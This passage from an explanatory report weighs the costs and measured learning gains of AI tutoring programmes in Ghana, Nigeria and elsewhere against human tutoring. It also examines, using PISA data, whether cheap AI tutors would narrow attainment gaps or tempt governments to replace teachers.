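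American schools commonly pay $1,000 to $2,500 per pupil a year for intensive tutoring by humans, in small groups several times a week. Even the frontier model costs at most a tenth of that. The table lists published programme costs and the gains that researchers measured.

| Programme | Cost per pupil | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rori in Ghana | About $5 a year | 0.37 standard deviations in mathematics |
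| After-school sessions in Nigeria | About $48 for six weeks | 0.23 standard deviations in English |
| Tutor CoPilot | About $10 a year, on top of the tutor | 4 points more lessons passed |
| Human tutoring for over 1,000 pupils | $1,000 to $2,500 a year | 0.16 standard deviations on average |

The last gain comes from a review of tutoring trials by Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken (2024). Pupils in small programmes in the same review gained more than twice as much. Rori appears to beat human tutoring at less than a hundredth of the price, but the comparison overstates its advantage. American trials mostly used general state tests, on which scores rise less than on tests matched to the lessons, and took place where pupils already learn more in a normal school day. AI tutoring may also lose some of its effect as it expands, as human tutoring did.

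Token prices barely affect the cost of the sessions in Nigeria. If each 90-minute session had 60 exchanges like those in the example, it would cost 9 cents in tokens on Luna, and all 12 sessions would cost $1.07. For two pupils sharing a computer, that is 54 cents each out of a total of $48 per pupil. The rest pays for things like teachers, computers and an internet connection, so a further 13-fold fall in token prices would save about 50 cents per pupil.

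### Whether cheap tutoring narrows the gap

The attainment gap that cheap tutoring would have to close is large. In PISA 2025, pupils from the most advantaged quarter of families scored 85 points higher in science than those from the least advantaged quarter, according to the OECD (2026). A standard deviation is roughly 100 points, so this is roughly two to five times the test-score gains in the table above. What a tutor does to the gap depends on who uses it regularly and how much they gain:

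new gap = old gap + (share of advantaged pupils who use it × their gain) − (share of disadvantaged pupils who use it × their gain)

The table applies this to four invented cases, with gains in PISA points.

| Case | Advantaged pupils: use, gain | Disadvantaged pupils: use, gain | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses it alike | 50%, 25 | 50%, 25 | 85 |
| Richer pupils use it twice as much | 60%, 25 | 30%, 25 | 92.5 |
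| The same, but poorer pupils gain twice as much | 60%, 12.5 | 30%, 25 | 85 |
| Only poorer schools run sessions | 0% | 80%, 25 | 65 |

If richer and poorer pupils use an AI tutor equally and gain equally from it, they all learn more, but the gap between them stays the same. The gap narrows only if poorer pupils use the tutor more or gain more from it.

There is a decent argument that poorer pupils would gain more from AI than richer ones. Families with money already buy help, and across the OECD, advantaged pupils are more likely to take extra science lessons outside school hours. AI may replace part of what a private tutor does, but it gives pupils with nobody to ask in the evening help they did not have before. Tutor CoPilot's results and the gains of girls in Nigeria fit this view. However, stronger pupils in Nigeria gained more than weaker ones, and an AI adviser for Kenyan shopkeepers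 helped only those already doing well.

A more serious problem is who would use it. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024) reviews studies of popular online mathematics programs and finds that the published gains came from the roughly 5% of pupils who used them as recommended, who tended to need the least help. The programs were often free to pupils. A chatbot may hold pupils' attention better than a set of exercises, but it can also do the exercises for them.

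Pupils therefore need supervision to learn from cheap language models, and it is scarcest where they need it most. In PISA, principals of disadvantaged schools reported more shortages of digital devices and staff, and less ability to use the devices in teaching. In those schools, 31% of pupils reported that devices distracted their class in most science lessons, compared with 26% in advantaged ones. Poorer pupils also reported a fall in family support since 2022. Low-income countries face more basic shortages. UNESCO estimated in 2023 that only about 40% of the world's primary schools were online. Language may be another obstacle, since both African trials required English, and a tutor that works well in English may work less well in the language a seven-year-old speaks at home.

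The gap in PISA scores between advantaged and disadvantaged pupils narrowed between 2022 and 2025, while AI use was spreading. According to the OECD's full report, this happened because advantaged pupils did worse, not because disadvantaged pupils did better. AI might have contributed to the decline, since richer pupils use it more often, but scores in many countries had been falling since before the pandemic. Either way, the narrower gap is not evidence that cheap AI tutors have started to help poorer pupils catch up.

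#### Tutors in place of teachers

Cheap AI tutors also tempt governments to save on teachers. About four in ten pupils in OECD countries attend schools whose principals reported that a teacher shortage hindered instruction, and UNESCO estimates that the world needs 44 million more teachers by 2030. The AI tutor Rori costs about $200 a year for a class of 40, roughly a month's pay for a Ghanaian teacher. A ministry with a vacant teaching post and little money may well choose the software instead of a teacher.

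An AI tutor could improve teaching at a village school with no mathematics teacher, because its pupils would otherwise not be taught mathematics. A school that could have hired a teacher would be worse off using the tutor instead. Richer schools would keep their teachers and add the same software, so their pupils would get a very different education from pupils who had only the software.

None of the trials in schools tested replacing teachers with AI. The Ghanaian pupils kept their normal lessons, the Nigerian pupils had teachers in the room, and the American and British tutors decided what to send. The closest case is the medical students who worked with AI alone, and they did worst. The gains in Ghana and Nigeria came from programmes that ran alongside teachers, so they are not evidence that a ministry can leave teaching posts empty.
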